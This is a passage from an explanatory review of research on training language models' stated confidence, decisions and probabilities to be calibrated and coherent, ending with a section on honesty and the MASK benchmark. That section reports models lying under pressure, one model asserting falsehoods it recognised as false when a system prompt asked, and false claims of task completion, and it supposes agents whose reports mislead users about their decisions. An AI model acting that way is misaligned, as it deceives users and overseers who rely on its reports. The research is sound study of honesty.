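| Mistral 7B | 23.0 → 48.9 | 25.6 → 22.9 | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 → 44.0 | 41.2 → 22.9 | 0.28 → 0.23 |

Only Gemma's readings moved closer together. Most of its stated and token probabilities were already between 90% and 100%, so most of its targets were too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may partly have learned to state high confidence more often. But its rank correlation also rose, to a still modest 0.42, which suggests that it learned something about individual questions.

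On a set of reading-comprehension questions, Mistral's mean gap rose from 19.5 to 52.5 points, with a standard deviation of 23.2. These figures imply that the average stated confidence was at least 47 points above or below the average token probability, so most of the disagreement was a shift in one direction. A fixed correction could remove the shift but couldn't repair the weaker rank correlation.

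DPO may be partly responsible, because it compares only two responses at a time. Its loss falls when "93%" becomes more likely relative to "80%", even if the model ends up stating 40% most of the time. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the rejected number was one point from the target or 70. A loss based on the distance between the stated number and the target would avoid both problems.

The training also changed the models' answers, even though the two responses in each pair always gave the same answer. Gemma's accuracy stayed within about a point of the original. Mistral's fell on all four sets, from 32.8% to 21.0% on one, while Llama's rose on all four, from 47.1% to 64.0% on one. The researchers think wrong answers in the training pairs could have lowered accuracy, but that doesn't explain Llama's improvement. When accuracy changes this much, some of the confidence readings before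 and after training are for different answers.

Zhang and colleagues treat token probability as a sign of the model's internal uncertainty. They acknowledge that their method is most useful when token probability is better calibrated than stated confidence, though they don't claim that it is. This dependence is a serious limitation for models trained to follow instructions, since Terranova and colleagues found that such training generally worsens the calibration of token probabilities.

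### Matching sampling agreement

Models can also be trained to state confidence that matches how often their sampled answers agree. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained three open models to hedge this way. They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and estimated how often the model's other answers were compatible with each one. They then added a matching phrase to each answer, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% or "very likely" for 80% to 90%. They kept rare answers as well as common ones so that training would not change how often the model gave each answer.

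The hedges were scored on how well they matched sampling agreement, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The largest model, OLMo 2 13B, scored 0.52 before training and 0.78 afterwards. Asking the untrained model to express its uncertainty raised its score only to 0.58. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will learn to state that answer with certainty.

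Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered an attempt to train numerical confidence in Gemma 3 4B. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.554. The main prediction was that training would improve this separation on new questions. Another was that the improvement would also hold among questions of similar difficulty.

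Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and counted the correct ones. The target confidence ran from 5% for no correct answers to 95% for ten. These targets depend on the answer key, so they can differ from sampling agreement. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its sampling agreement is 1 but its target is 5%.

The plan kept only the questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, 963 of which the model had answered correctly all ten times. At least 87% of the training examples therefore had the same target, 95%. The model could do well in training by stating 95% for every question, which is the constant solution again.

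The main prediction failed. AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the model stated near-maximum confidence even more often than before. Under the rules Cacioli had registered, this result meant the study should stop.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, an unplanned, exploratory change. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets reached only 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format. The trained model also did better than a measure based on token probabilities at the start of the answer, which had an AUROC of 0.701.

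The rescued model still didn't express degrees of confidence. It stated 5% for 494 of the 1,000 test questions and 95% for 498. It got 22.3% of the first group right and 77.1% of the second, so both numbers were too extreme by 17 or 18 points. This probably reflects the training data, since the model had answered 85% of the training questions either always correctly or never correctly. The other prediction required the model to rank questions within the same band of difficulty, which it also failed to do.

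Accuracy on trivia fell to 49.7%, almost the same drop as with the filter, so wrong answers in the training data are unlikely to be the main cause. On a separate multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the trained model also answered in a different format, which may have helped it use information it had already learned. These results all come from one small model and one training run, so they need replication.

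Training only the stated confidence might damage the answers less. *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) also estimates its targets from repeated outputs, but trains the model's expressions of uncertainty instead of the full response. The paper reports better-ranked uncertainty and lower calibration error on factual, mathematical and multiple-choice questions.

### Training on correctness

Developers who know the correct answers can train stated confidence on them directly, without using another reading as the anchor. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with a loss based on the probabilities q_0 to q_100 that a model assigns to stating each whole percentage. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

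Σ q_i × (y − i/100)².

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model always states 70%, its expected loss is 0.21. If it states 60% half the time and 80% half the time, its expected loss is 0.22, even though the average is still 70%. The extra 0.01 is the variance of the stated numbers. Li and colleagues prove the general result that the loss is lowest when the model always states the available number closest to the answer's chance of being right. The loss therefore rewards agreement between repeated answers as well as calibration.

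Three open models were trained on 2,000 questions. On new questions of the same kind, Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.480 to 0.041. Across five sets of questions, including four unlike the training set, its average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108, and its average AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. Qwen2.5 7B improved much less and still had an ECE of 0.421 on questions like those in the training set. Accuracy usually fell slightly.

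Many newer methods use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for complete responses it has generated. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) explains that they do this because a written number is a random draw from the model's possible outputs, so a developer can't directly calculate how a small change in the weights would change it. The calibration signal therefore has to reach the model as a reward. ConfTuner avoids the need for a reward by using the probabilities of all the numbers the model could have written.

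In Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model reasons, answers, and states a confidence q. Its reward is

y − (q − y)².

If the model states q = p for an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

The first term is needed because, without it, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get 0. The model could then be perfectly calibrated by always being wrong. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic score causes the same problem even with the first term, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19.

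Damani and colleagues compared this reward with the usual reward for correctness alone, using Qwen2.5 7B and questions that required several facts. The ECE was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the usual one, while accuracy was similar, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with the usual reward and 0.40 before any training. When the model assessed the same answer several times, its stated confidences were usually similar. Its confidences in rival answers added up to about 1 on familiar questions, but still to more than 1 on unfamiliar ones.

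Guo and colleagues found that training with a reward based on squared error improved calibration more when the model stated its confidence as a decimal rather than an integer.

*CALIBER* (2026) notes that some methods ask for confidence before the answer and others ask afterwards. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate its chance of getting the question right, while afterwards it can also consider how the reasoning went. The two numbers can differ for good reason, so developers shouldn't train them to match. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses stated confidence from both the reasoning and the final answer.

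### Whether training one reading moves the others

In theory, training several formats on correctness could make them agree. A proper scoring rule pushes each reading towards the probability that the claim is true, given the information that reading uses. Two readings that use the same information therefore move towards the same number, but if they use different information, they can both be calibrated and still disagree, as in the earlier example where a model stated 0.70 for every claim but its token probabilities were all 0 or 1.

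Steyvers and colleagues tested whether training in one format improves another. They trained some models to state a numerical confidence and others to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. They then tested both tasks on questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions, which were not in the training data.

Neither kind of training helped with the other task. After GPT-4.1 mini learned to state confidence, its pairwise choices matched the order of sampling agreement slightly less often than before. After it learned to make pairwise choices, its stated confidence had the same ECE and a slightly lower AUROC. The unchanged ECE is unsurprising, because pairwise choices have no absolute scale. But the model apparently didn't use what it had learned about the order of the questions, which could have raised its AUROC.

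Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned the two tasks as separate routines. Alternatively, there may have been little improvement to transfer, since the model improved only modestly even on the trained task when the subjects were unfamiliar. However, the confidence intervals were narrow enough to rule out an equally large improvement on the untrained task. The test also changed both the subject and the task, so transfer might be better on familiar subjects.

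Training GPT-4.1 mini on both tasks together, rather than on one, raised the AUROC of its stated confidence by 0.03, lowered the ECE by 0.04, and raised its score for pairwise choices from 0.67 to 0.73. Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence improved by similar amounts, but its score for pairwise choices fell from 0.69 to 0.66. These scores compare each task with sampling agreement or correctness, so they don't measure whether a model's pairwise choices agree with the confidence it states for the same questions.

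ConfTuner's results are more encouraging for formats that resemble each other. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to state confidence as a percentage, then asked it to rate its confidence as high, medium or low. Its average AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the original model. When they asked it to express uncertainty in its own words and used GPT-4o to convert those words to percentages, its average ECE was 0.148, compared with 0.191 for the original. Percentages and phrases both describe confidence in a single answer, and Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma uses the same stored signal for both. That could explain why improvements carry over between them more easily than to pairwise choices. But Li and colleagues measured each format against correctness, so a model could improve in both and still say "medium" about an answer to which it would give 90%.

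Some results that appear to show transfer are only weak evidence of it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT also improves confidence read from token probabilities. This reading is the expected value of the stated confidence, computed from the probabilities of the digits in the confidence number. On unfamiliar questions, its mean squared error fell from 0.312 to 0.228. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on which digit the model happens to write, but the result doesn't show whether confidence read from the answer's own tokens or from P(True) improves too.

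Training on correctness could even make stated confidence and token probabilities diverge. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the usual reward was right 63% of the time, and its stated confidence and the average probability of its answer's tokens had ECEs of 0.37 and 0.36. Both readings therefore probably averaged close to 1, which means they agreed with each other but were far too high. The researchers say the token probabilities were high because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the answer's tokens are almost certain by the time it writes them.

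The new reward lowered average stated confidence to roughly the model's accuracy of 62%, but it did not reward the model for being less certain about which words came next. If the token probabilities stayed near 1, the two readings, which had agreed almost completely, would have ended up more than 0.30 apart. Training the answer's tokens to match the stated confidence would be a poor remedy, because the model would more often have to write answers that contradicted its own reasoning.

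## Training decisions and probabilities to fit together

Developers can also keep a model's stated probabilities and train its decisions to follow from them. In the Baikal example, they would accept the stated 0.80 and teach the model to bet accordingly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tested this approach on six small models (2 to 12 billion parameters) from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. The researchers chose small models because many organizations can't send their data to a frontier model, or can't afford to call one for every decision.

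### Eight versions of one decision

The cases came from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. The researchers took ten records from each dataset and rewrote them as prose. One describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. The model has to judge how likely the student is to drop out and decide whether to intervene.

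Acting unnecessarily has one cost, c_FP, and failing to act when the event happens has another, c_FN. A model that wants the lowest expected cost should act when its probability is at least

c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the threshold for intervening is a dropout probability of 100/1,100, or about 0.09. Above that threshold, the model should intervene even if it predicts that the student will probably stay.

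The researchers used five thresholds between 0.09 and 0.91 and described each decision in eight ways, which they grouped into four classes:

| Class | Framings | The choice |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Intervention, insurance | Pay a certain cost or risk a larger loss |
| Stakes | Bet, trading contract | Stake money on the event or decline |
| Sure or uncertain payment | Flat fee or contingent fee, selling now or holding out | Take a sure amount or a larger one that depends on the event |
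| Ratios | Relative costs, relative rewards | Act or hold, knowing only how the two costs or rewards compare |

The prompts never mentioned the threshold, so the model had to work it out from the payoffs. It reported a probability and a decision in the same response, which let the researchers measure two errors separately. Belief distortion error is the average difference between the probability in that response and the one the model gave earlier from the evidence alone. Belief-conditional decision error is the share of decisions that don't minimize expected cost given the probability reported with them.

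Suppose a model gives the student a 0.30 chance of dropping out, then lowers this to 0.05 after seeing the costs and doesn't intervene. Its decision fits the new probability, so there is no decision error, but there is a distortion of 0.25. If it had kept the probability at 0.30 and still not intervened, there would be a decision error and no distortion.

Some distortion is only sampling noise, because the researchers compared a single answer with the mean of five earlier ones. If σ_C is the standard deviation of the answers given with decisions and σ_A that of the earlier answers, noise alone should produce an average difference of about

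√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

If both standard deviations are 0.10, the noise floor is 0.087. To remove it, the researchers subtracted its square from the square of the measured distortion and took the square root. A measured distortion of 0.20 would therefore leave an excess of √(0.20² − 0.087²), or 0.18.

Each training answer contained the model's own earlier average probability and the action that minimized expected cost at that probability, regardless of the true outcome. If the model had given a student a 0.30 chance of dropping out and the student graduated, the target was still 0.30 and "intervene". In direct training, the answer contained only the probability and the decision. In reasoning training, it also included a worked calculation of the payoffs and some of the model's earlier reasoning about the evidence, with the final number changed to the average.

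### What carried over to new cases

Before training, between a quarter and a half of the models' direct decisions contradicted the probability the model gave in the same response. Larger models were barely more consistent than smaller ones.

Some of these contradictions may have come from risk aversion. At a threshold of 0.50, insurance costs 100 and protects against a loss of 200. A model with a credence of 0.45 has an expected loss of 90 without insurance, but it might still pay the 100 if it is risk-averse. Among the direct prompts, only the two ratio framings included an instruction to choose by expected cost or reward. Training towards the expected-cost rule therefore removes risk aversion as well as mistakes.

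Direct training reduced decision errors for every model in every test. The improvement carried over well to the five datasets held out of training. On those datasets, five of the six models had error rates within 0.03 of their rates on familiar subjects, and the sixth had a lower error rate than on familiar subjects.

Errors were more common on framings absent from training. They increased when training included the trading contract but not the bet, and increased further when it included neither. When training omitted a whole class, between 16% and 43% of decisions in that class still contradicted the model's probability.

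Probabilities showed the opposite pattern. Direct training reduced excess distortion from 0.16–0.24 to 0.02–0.12. The distortion rose by at most 0.02 with unfamiliar framings but doubled or tripled with unfamiliar subjects.

The difference makes sense because the two skills depend on different parts of the prompt. To apply a decision rule, the model has to find the threshold in a description of payoffs. It has to recognize, for example, that a premium of 100 against a loss of 200 implies the same threshold as a sure 100 against a possible 200. After that, the calculation is the same whether the subject is students or steel plates. To keep its probability steady, the model has to ignore the payoffs and interpret the evidence as it did before, and the evidence changes with the subject. The training answers also contained probabilities for the 15 familiar subjects, so the models may have partly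 learned which numbers to give for those.

Written reasoning helped most models. Before training, the three strongest models got 5% to 8% of their decisions wrong when they reasoned first. Reasoning training cut this to under 2% for familiar framings. But three models did worse than their untrained versions when a whole class of framings was new. They may have learned to apply a familiar calculation to unfamiliar payoffs that it didn't fit.

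The researchers also tested whether models noticed when a decision had no correct answer. They replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details, such as how long the intervention takes. Untrained models answering directly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Direct training for this task raised the figure to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. These models still made the wrong decision in 12% to 27% of cases with complete information, so the researchers had them pass the cases they judged complete to a model with reasoning training. For five of the six models, this combination gave the highest overall accuracy, between 88% and 99%.

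These results concern coherence, not accuracy. A model that overstates probabilities will learn to act on overstated probabilities. The model also wrote a probability next to every decision, so the experiment doesn't show whether its choices would fit its credence if it weren't asked for one. The experiment didn't test token probabilities either.

### Finding a guaranteed loss

A developer might not want to treat any one reading as correct. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes penalties for inconsistency that require neither a trusted reading nor labels showing which claims are true. One penalty uses Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens.

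Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to rain and 0.30 to no rain. If it will buy or sell tickets at these prices, and each winning ticket pays 1 point, a trader can sell it one ticket of each kind for a total of 1.10 points. Exactly one ticket will win, so the trader makes 0.10 points whether or not it rains.

Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of prices allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them. So if the model's answers allow no Dutch book, no other test of those answers can show that they violate the laws of probability.

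To find the best Dutch book, let p_i be the model's price for claim i and b_i the number of tickets the trader buys, with negative numbers for sales. In a possible world ω, the trader's profit is

Σ b_i × (y_i(ω) − p_i),

where y_i(ω) is 1 if claim i is true in that world and 0 if it is false. The trader chooses the b_i to make the lowest profit across all worlds as high as possible. Andrews's penalty is this guaranteed profit. The sizes of the bets, ignoring signs, can add up to at most 1, because otherwise the trader could double any profit by doubling every bet. In the rain example, the trader would sell half a ticket of each kind, so the penalty is 0.05.

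This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. The researcher can generate events whose logical relations are known in advance, such as "rain in Boston" and "rain in both Boston and New York", and doesn't need to wait to find out whether they happen.

The penalty also measures how far the prices are from coherence. It equals the largest change to any one price, under the correction that makes this largest change as small as possible. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof of this known result. For rain, lowering both prices by 0.05 gives 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1.

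In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used linear programs to test models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, especially when the events had richer logical relations. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence roughly tenfold.

### One claim at two prices

Andrews writes that violations caused by rewording a problem "count" and deserve a penalty. A researcher could extend this idea to elicitation methods by treating the credence from each method as a price for the same ticket.

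In the Baikal example, the stated probability gives a price of 0.80 and the bets give a price of 0.49. A trader sells the model half a ticket at 0.80 for 0.40 points and buys half a ticket from it at 0.49 for 0.245 points. If the claim is true, the trader pays 0.5 points on one half-ticket and collects 0.5 on the other, and if it is false, neither pays anything, so the trader keeps the 0.155-point difference either way.

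But this profit may be only theoretical. De Finetti's argument requires the model to buy and sell at every price it states, and the 0.80 was an answer to a question about probability, not a price. A risk-averse model wouldn't pay 80 points for a 100-point ticket even if its credence were 0.80. If the 0.49 reflects the risk aversion described earlier, it isn't a credence. Correcting for that risk aversion raises the bet reading to 0.70 and reduces the apparent profit to 0.05.

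Training against the uncorrected penalty could do harm, because the model could reduce the penalty by becoming less averse to risk or by lowering an accurate stated probability. Before treating the Dutch book as real, a researcher should offer the model both trades and check that it accepts them.

Another of Andrews's penalties allows for risk aversion. It uses a theorem by the economists Echenique and Saito about how people divide a budget between tickets that pay in different circumstances. The theorem states when a set of purchases fits a single credence for each circumstance and a single attitude to risk, provided the buyer isn't risk-seeking.

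Suppose a ticket that pays if the Baikal claim is true costs 0.80, a ticket that pays if it is false costs 0.20, and the model buys more "true" tickets. A risk-averse buyer can avoid risk by holding equal numbers of both, so buying more of one makes sense only if its price is no higher than the buyer's credence that it will pay. The model's credence in the claim must therefore be at least 0.80. If the prices later change to 0.40 for "true" and 0.60 for "false" and the model buys more "false" tickets, its credence in the claim must be at most 0.40, and no amount of risk aversion can make the two purchases consistent.

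Andrews knew of no published tests of this kind on language models. The method would also penalize ambiguity aversion, which some people might want in a system that faces real uncertainty. However, economists have developed weaker tests that permit ambiguity aversion.

### Coherent answers in formats that disagree

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for three kinds of Dutch book. The first arises when a model gives different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, the second when it gives an event a lower probability than a narrower event included in it, and the third when its probabilities don't satisfy a sum they should satisfy exactly.

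Only the Dutch book based on two descriptions resembles a case where elicitation methods give different credences. The others test coherence across different claims, and a model can pass those tests in every format even if its credence in the same claim varies between formats.

Dragonevskiy found this pattern in small Qwen2.5 models by reading token probabilities in several formats, including yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. The typical penalty within a format was close to zero, but comparing the Russian and English formats gave an average guaranteed profit of 0.151 for the smallest model:

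| Model | Median penalty within a format | Average profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 |

A profit of 0.151 corresponds to a gap of about 0.30 between the two probabilities. The low penalties within formats are less impressive than they look, because the two larger models gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1. A model that always answers this way can easily pass many coherence tests, whether or not its answers are accurate.

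Ordinary training on text can make a model give the same claim different credences in different formats. Suppose half the texts about a claim assert it and half deny it, but 70% assert it in a quiz format and only 30% do in another format. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim 0.70 in the quiz format and 0.30 in the other. Dragonevskiy proves a general version of this result and points out that more data won't remove the gap. The format helps predict what an author will write, but the format a user happens to choose is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

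### Training for consistency

Dragonevskiy then used Dutch-book profits as a training loss for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The loss penalized inconsistent answers across the Russian and English formats, and across each claim and its negation. The model also trained on factual questions with known answers.

Two of the first four training runs became consistent but lost accuracy, and their performance on a simple reasoning test fell to chance. Some of the collapsed answers were near 0.50, while others were extreme and matched each other but not the facts. This is a version of the constant-answer problem described earlier.

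Adding a squared-error penalty for claims whose truth was known made training more stable. Across ten runs, the average profit between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 for models trained only on the factual questions. Accuracy on new facts was about the same, at 84.8% and 83.2%. Two of the ten runs still failed a stability test, one of them narrowly. The test used new claims but the same formats as training, so the result doesn't show that agreement would extend to bets or stated probabilities.

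Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models to be consistent over time. They had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers still in view. A coherent model's probability for an option may change after each answer, but not in a predictable direction. This is called the martingale property. For example, if a model gives option A a probability of 0.60, and choosing A would raise it to 0.70, then choosing something else should lower it to 0.45, because 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.60.

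Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Kim and colleagues trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones, without using the correct answers. Drift fell substantially for both Llama and OLMo 3 7B, on questions like those used in training and on two other question sets.

The effect on calibration was mixed. The researchers tested each model on three sets of questions, with one or five sample answers in the prompt. Compared with the untrained model under the same conditions, ECE fell in eight of the 12 cases and rose in four. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing drift doesn't by itself guarantee good calibration. Their method also uses only one format, so it doesn't directly train the model to be consistent across formats.

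The October 2026 decision study held stated probabilities fixed and changed decisions. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model's statements to match its behaviour. They taught the model to write sequences of flips for 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For half of the coins, they also taught it to state this chance. For the others, it saw only flips, and the chances it stated poorly predicted the flips it wrote.

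The researchers then rewarded the model for stating chances that predicted its own flips. They used 40 of the coins it had learned only from flips and kept the other ten for testing. On those ten, the R² between the stated chance and the model's own frequency of heads rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. The stated chances also had an R² of 0.63 with the true ones, which the model had never seen stated for these coins. A model can therefore learn to report a probability that is implicit in its behaviour. The stated chances tracked the true ones because the model had already learned to flip the coins fairly accurately. If its flips had been wrong, the reward would have favoured stating the same wrong chances.

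### Consistency as a side effect of accuracy

If a model's probabilities were perfectly accurate, they would also be coherent, so training for accuracy might improve coherence without a separate penalty. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The rewards depended only on the model's answers, its stated probabilities and what happened.

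They then tested the model's coherence with a method from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). The method also measures a trader's guaranteed profit, but in a simulated market whose prices move as the trader trades. Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.49 for the same claim would score about 0.11, and a score of 0.01 is enough to fail a check.

| Check | Score before training | Score after training | Change |
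|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of a claim | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| A claim and its consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Two claims and their conjunction | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| A claim and its negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text gives an overall improvement of 44%, but its detailed results show the 15% in the table. Results improved on most checks, so training on outcomes seems to have improved coherence somewhat. The poorer result for negations is surprising, because negation is one of the simplest checks. The result may be due to most of the training questions being open-ended and hard to answer correctly. A model that learns to give low probabilities to its guesses might also give low probabilities to both a claim and its negation.

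None of the ten checks compares different elicitation methods. Dragonevskiy's experiments test more directly whether accuracy training makes credences agree across formats. In one version, the model trained on factual questions with the squared-error penalty but without the Dutch-book penalty. The median penalty for negations fell from 0.282 to 0.118, but the average profit between the Russian and English formats was 0.137, higher than the 0.116 from training on the factual questions alone. Only adding the Dutch-book penalty lowered it, to 0.041.

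This model was small and far from perfectly accurate. A stronger model that learned more from the same training might have moved closer to the truth in both formats, which would have limited how much its answers could differ between them. But when a model can't determine the answer, as with most forecasts, its probabilities can still differ widely between formats after accuracy training.

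## Whether trained agreement makes a model more honest

Suppose that, after training, a model that once gave the Baikal claim four different credences gives it 0.80 under every elicitation method. Whether the model has become more honest depends on what its reports should match. Some researchers call a model honest if its reports match its credences, while others call it honest if its reports match how often it is right. Users may care more about whether the reports match the credences that guide its actions.

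### Three meanings of honesty

People ordinarily call someone honest if they say what they believe, even when they are wrong. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) apply this standard to language models in *The MASK Benchmark*, defining a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made to get someone to accept it as true.

Agreement between elicitation methods doesn't guarantee this kind of honesty. Suppose a model's credence in the Baikal claim is 0.93, but it has learned to state 0.80 and to choose bets and lotteries as if its credence were 0.80. All the methods then give the same wrong reading. (This assumes that a credence is an internal state. An interpretationist would say that nothing makes 0.93 the true credence if the model always acts as if it were 0.80.) Disagreement doesn't prove dishonesty either. A risk-averse model with a credence of 0.70 can state 0.70 and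 sell a 100-point ticket for 49 points without misreporting anything. But if there is good independent evidence that reference lotteries measure a model's credence correctly, a researcher can also trust any method that agrees with them.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different standard, under which a model's confidence on a question should equal its actual chance of answering correctly, as estimated from 20 sampled answers. A model that gives a credence of 0.90 to each of 100 claims by every method fails this standard if only 60 are true, even if 0.90 is its sincere credence. Most people would call that model mistaken, not dishonest. If two methods give the same number for every claim, they have the same expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC. A developer therefore only has to check one of them, but the agreement doesn't make either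 one better calibrated.

Reports can also be honest in the sense that they match the credence that guides the model's actions. Suppose a coding agent is about to release a program. Testing takes one hour and would catch any serious bug, which would otherwise take five hours to repair, so testing is worthwhile if the chance of a bug is above 0.20. The agent gives this chance as 0.30 when it states a probability, bets or chooses between lotteries, but it releases the program without testing. Its elicited credences agree, but anyone who used them to predict its behaviour would be wrong. Deciding whether to test is not much like betting, and the agreement covers only the kinds of action that the elicitation methods include.

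### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) contains 1,500 examples. Each pairs a factual claim with a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false about that claim, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal.

The researchers also ask the model about the claim neutrally, three times. If the claim has a yes-or-no answer, they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another language model extracts the definite claim, if any, from each response. The researchers measure honesty by comparing what the model says under pressure with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the truth.

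A model's honesty is separate from its accuracy. For example, the poverty rate in the United States in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that gives this figure when asked neutrally but writes 4% under pressure has lied, even though its neutral answer was accurate. If it gives 15% both times, it is honest but inaccurate.

In early 2025, Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on the MASK benchmark, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between training compute and accuracy was 0.87, but the correlation between training compute and honesty was −0.60. Some of the decline in honesty may come from the scoring, because smaller models gave inconsistent answers more often and MASK doesn't count a statement as a lie unless the model has a consistent belief.

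Newer models can do much better, but progress hasn't been steady. Scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, range from about 42% to 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's model reports, gives Claude Mythos Preview an honesty rate of 95.4%, compared with 90.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a lower rate for that model than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview.

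Mythos 5.1 was more likely to follow system prompts that asked it to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked. It identified the claims as false in its reasoning but complied, partly because it classified the request as "low-harm". But it was less likely to claim falsely that it had completed a task, so different measures of honesty can move in opposite directions.

Training for agreement could change a model's MASK score without changing how often the model lies when it has a belief. The score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, including those where it evades the question or has no clear belief. According to Scale Labs, these make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. Suppose a model has no clear belief in 20 of 100 examples and lies in 20 of the other 80, so it scores 80%. Training then makes its neutral answers consistent, so that it counts as having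 a belief in all 100. If it still lies in a quarter of the examples where it has a belief, it now lies 25 times and scores 75%. Researchers comparing models before and after agreement training should therefore also report lies as a share of the examples where the model has a belief, which is 25% both times here.

MASK also compares definite answers rather than credences, so it isn't designed to detect a model that has a credence of 0.60 but claims under pressure to be 95% sure. A researcher could test for such exaggeration by asking for a stated probability with and without the pressure.

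### What agreement would offer

A user usually sees a model's credence in only one format. Someone who reads "80%" in an answer can't easily check it by running a hundred lottery choices, and many companies don't reveal token probabilities. If the methods agree, a developer's checks on bets or token probabilities also apply to the number the user sees.

Agreement also makes it harder for a model to give different people different estimates of the same risk. Suppose a builder asks for the chance that a bridge will need repairs within a year, and the model says 10%. An insurer then asks the same model to choose a policy for the bridge, and it chooses as if the chance were 40%. The builder has received a more reassuring answer than the insurer. A model with the same credence in every format couldn't do this merely because one person asked for a probability and the other asked for a choice.

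This protection doesn't extend to differences that the format didn't cause. Mythos 5.1 gave different answers because its instructions differed, and a model could give the same credence across neutral bets, lotteries and questions while still lying under pressure. A developer could treat the pressured and neutral prompts as two more formats that should produce the same credence, since an instruction to assert a claim isn't evidence for it.

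Agreement between reports and decisions would also make a model easier to supervise. If a model should order a test whenever the chance of disease is above 0.20, and it states a probability of 0.30, the hospital can predict that it will order the test. The hospital can also change the threshold and predict which decisions will change. The benefit would be largest for weaker models, because *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that their stated probabilities summarized the beliefs behind their decisions much less well than the best models' stated probabilities did.

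### Why consistency does not identify knowledge

Readings can agree on a number that has nothing to do with the truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is a serious problem for contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find what a model knows without using any correct answers. CCS trains a probe on the model's activations for two versions of each question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

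Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its output for the "No" version. CCS minimizes

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

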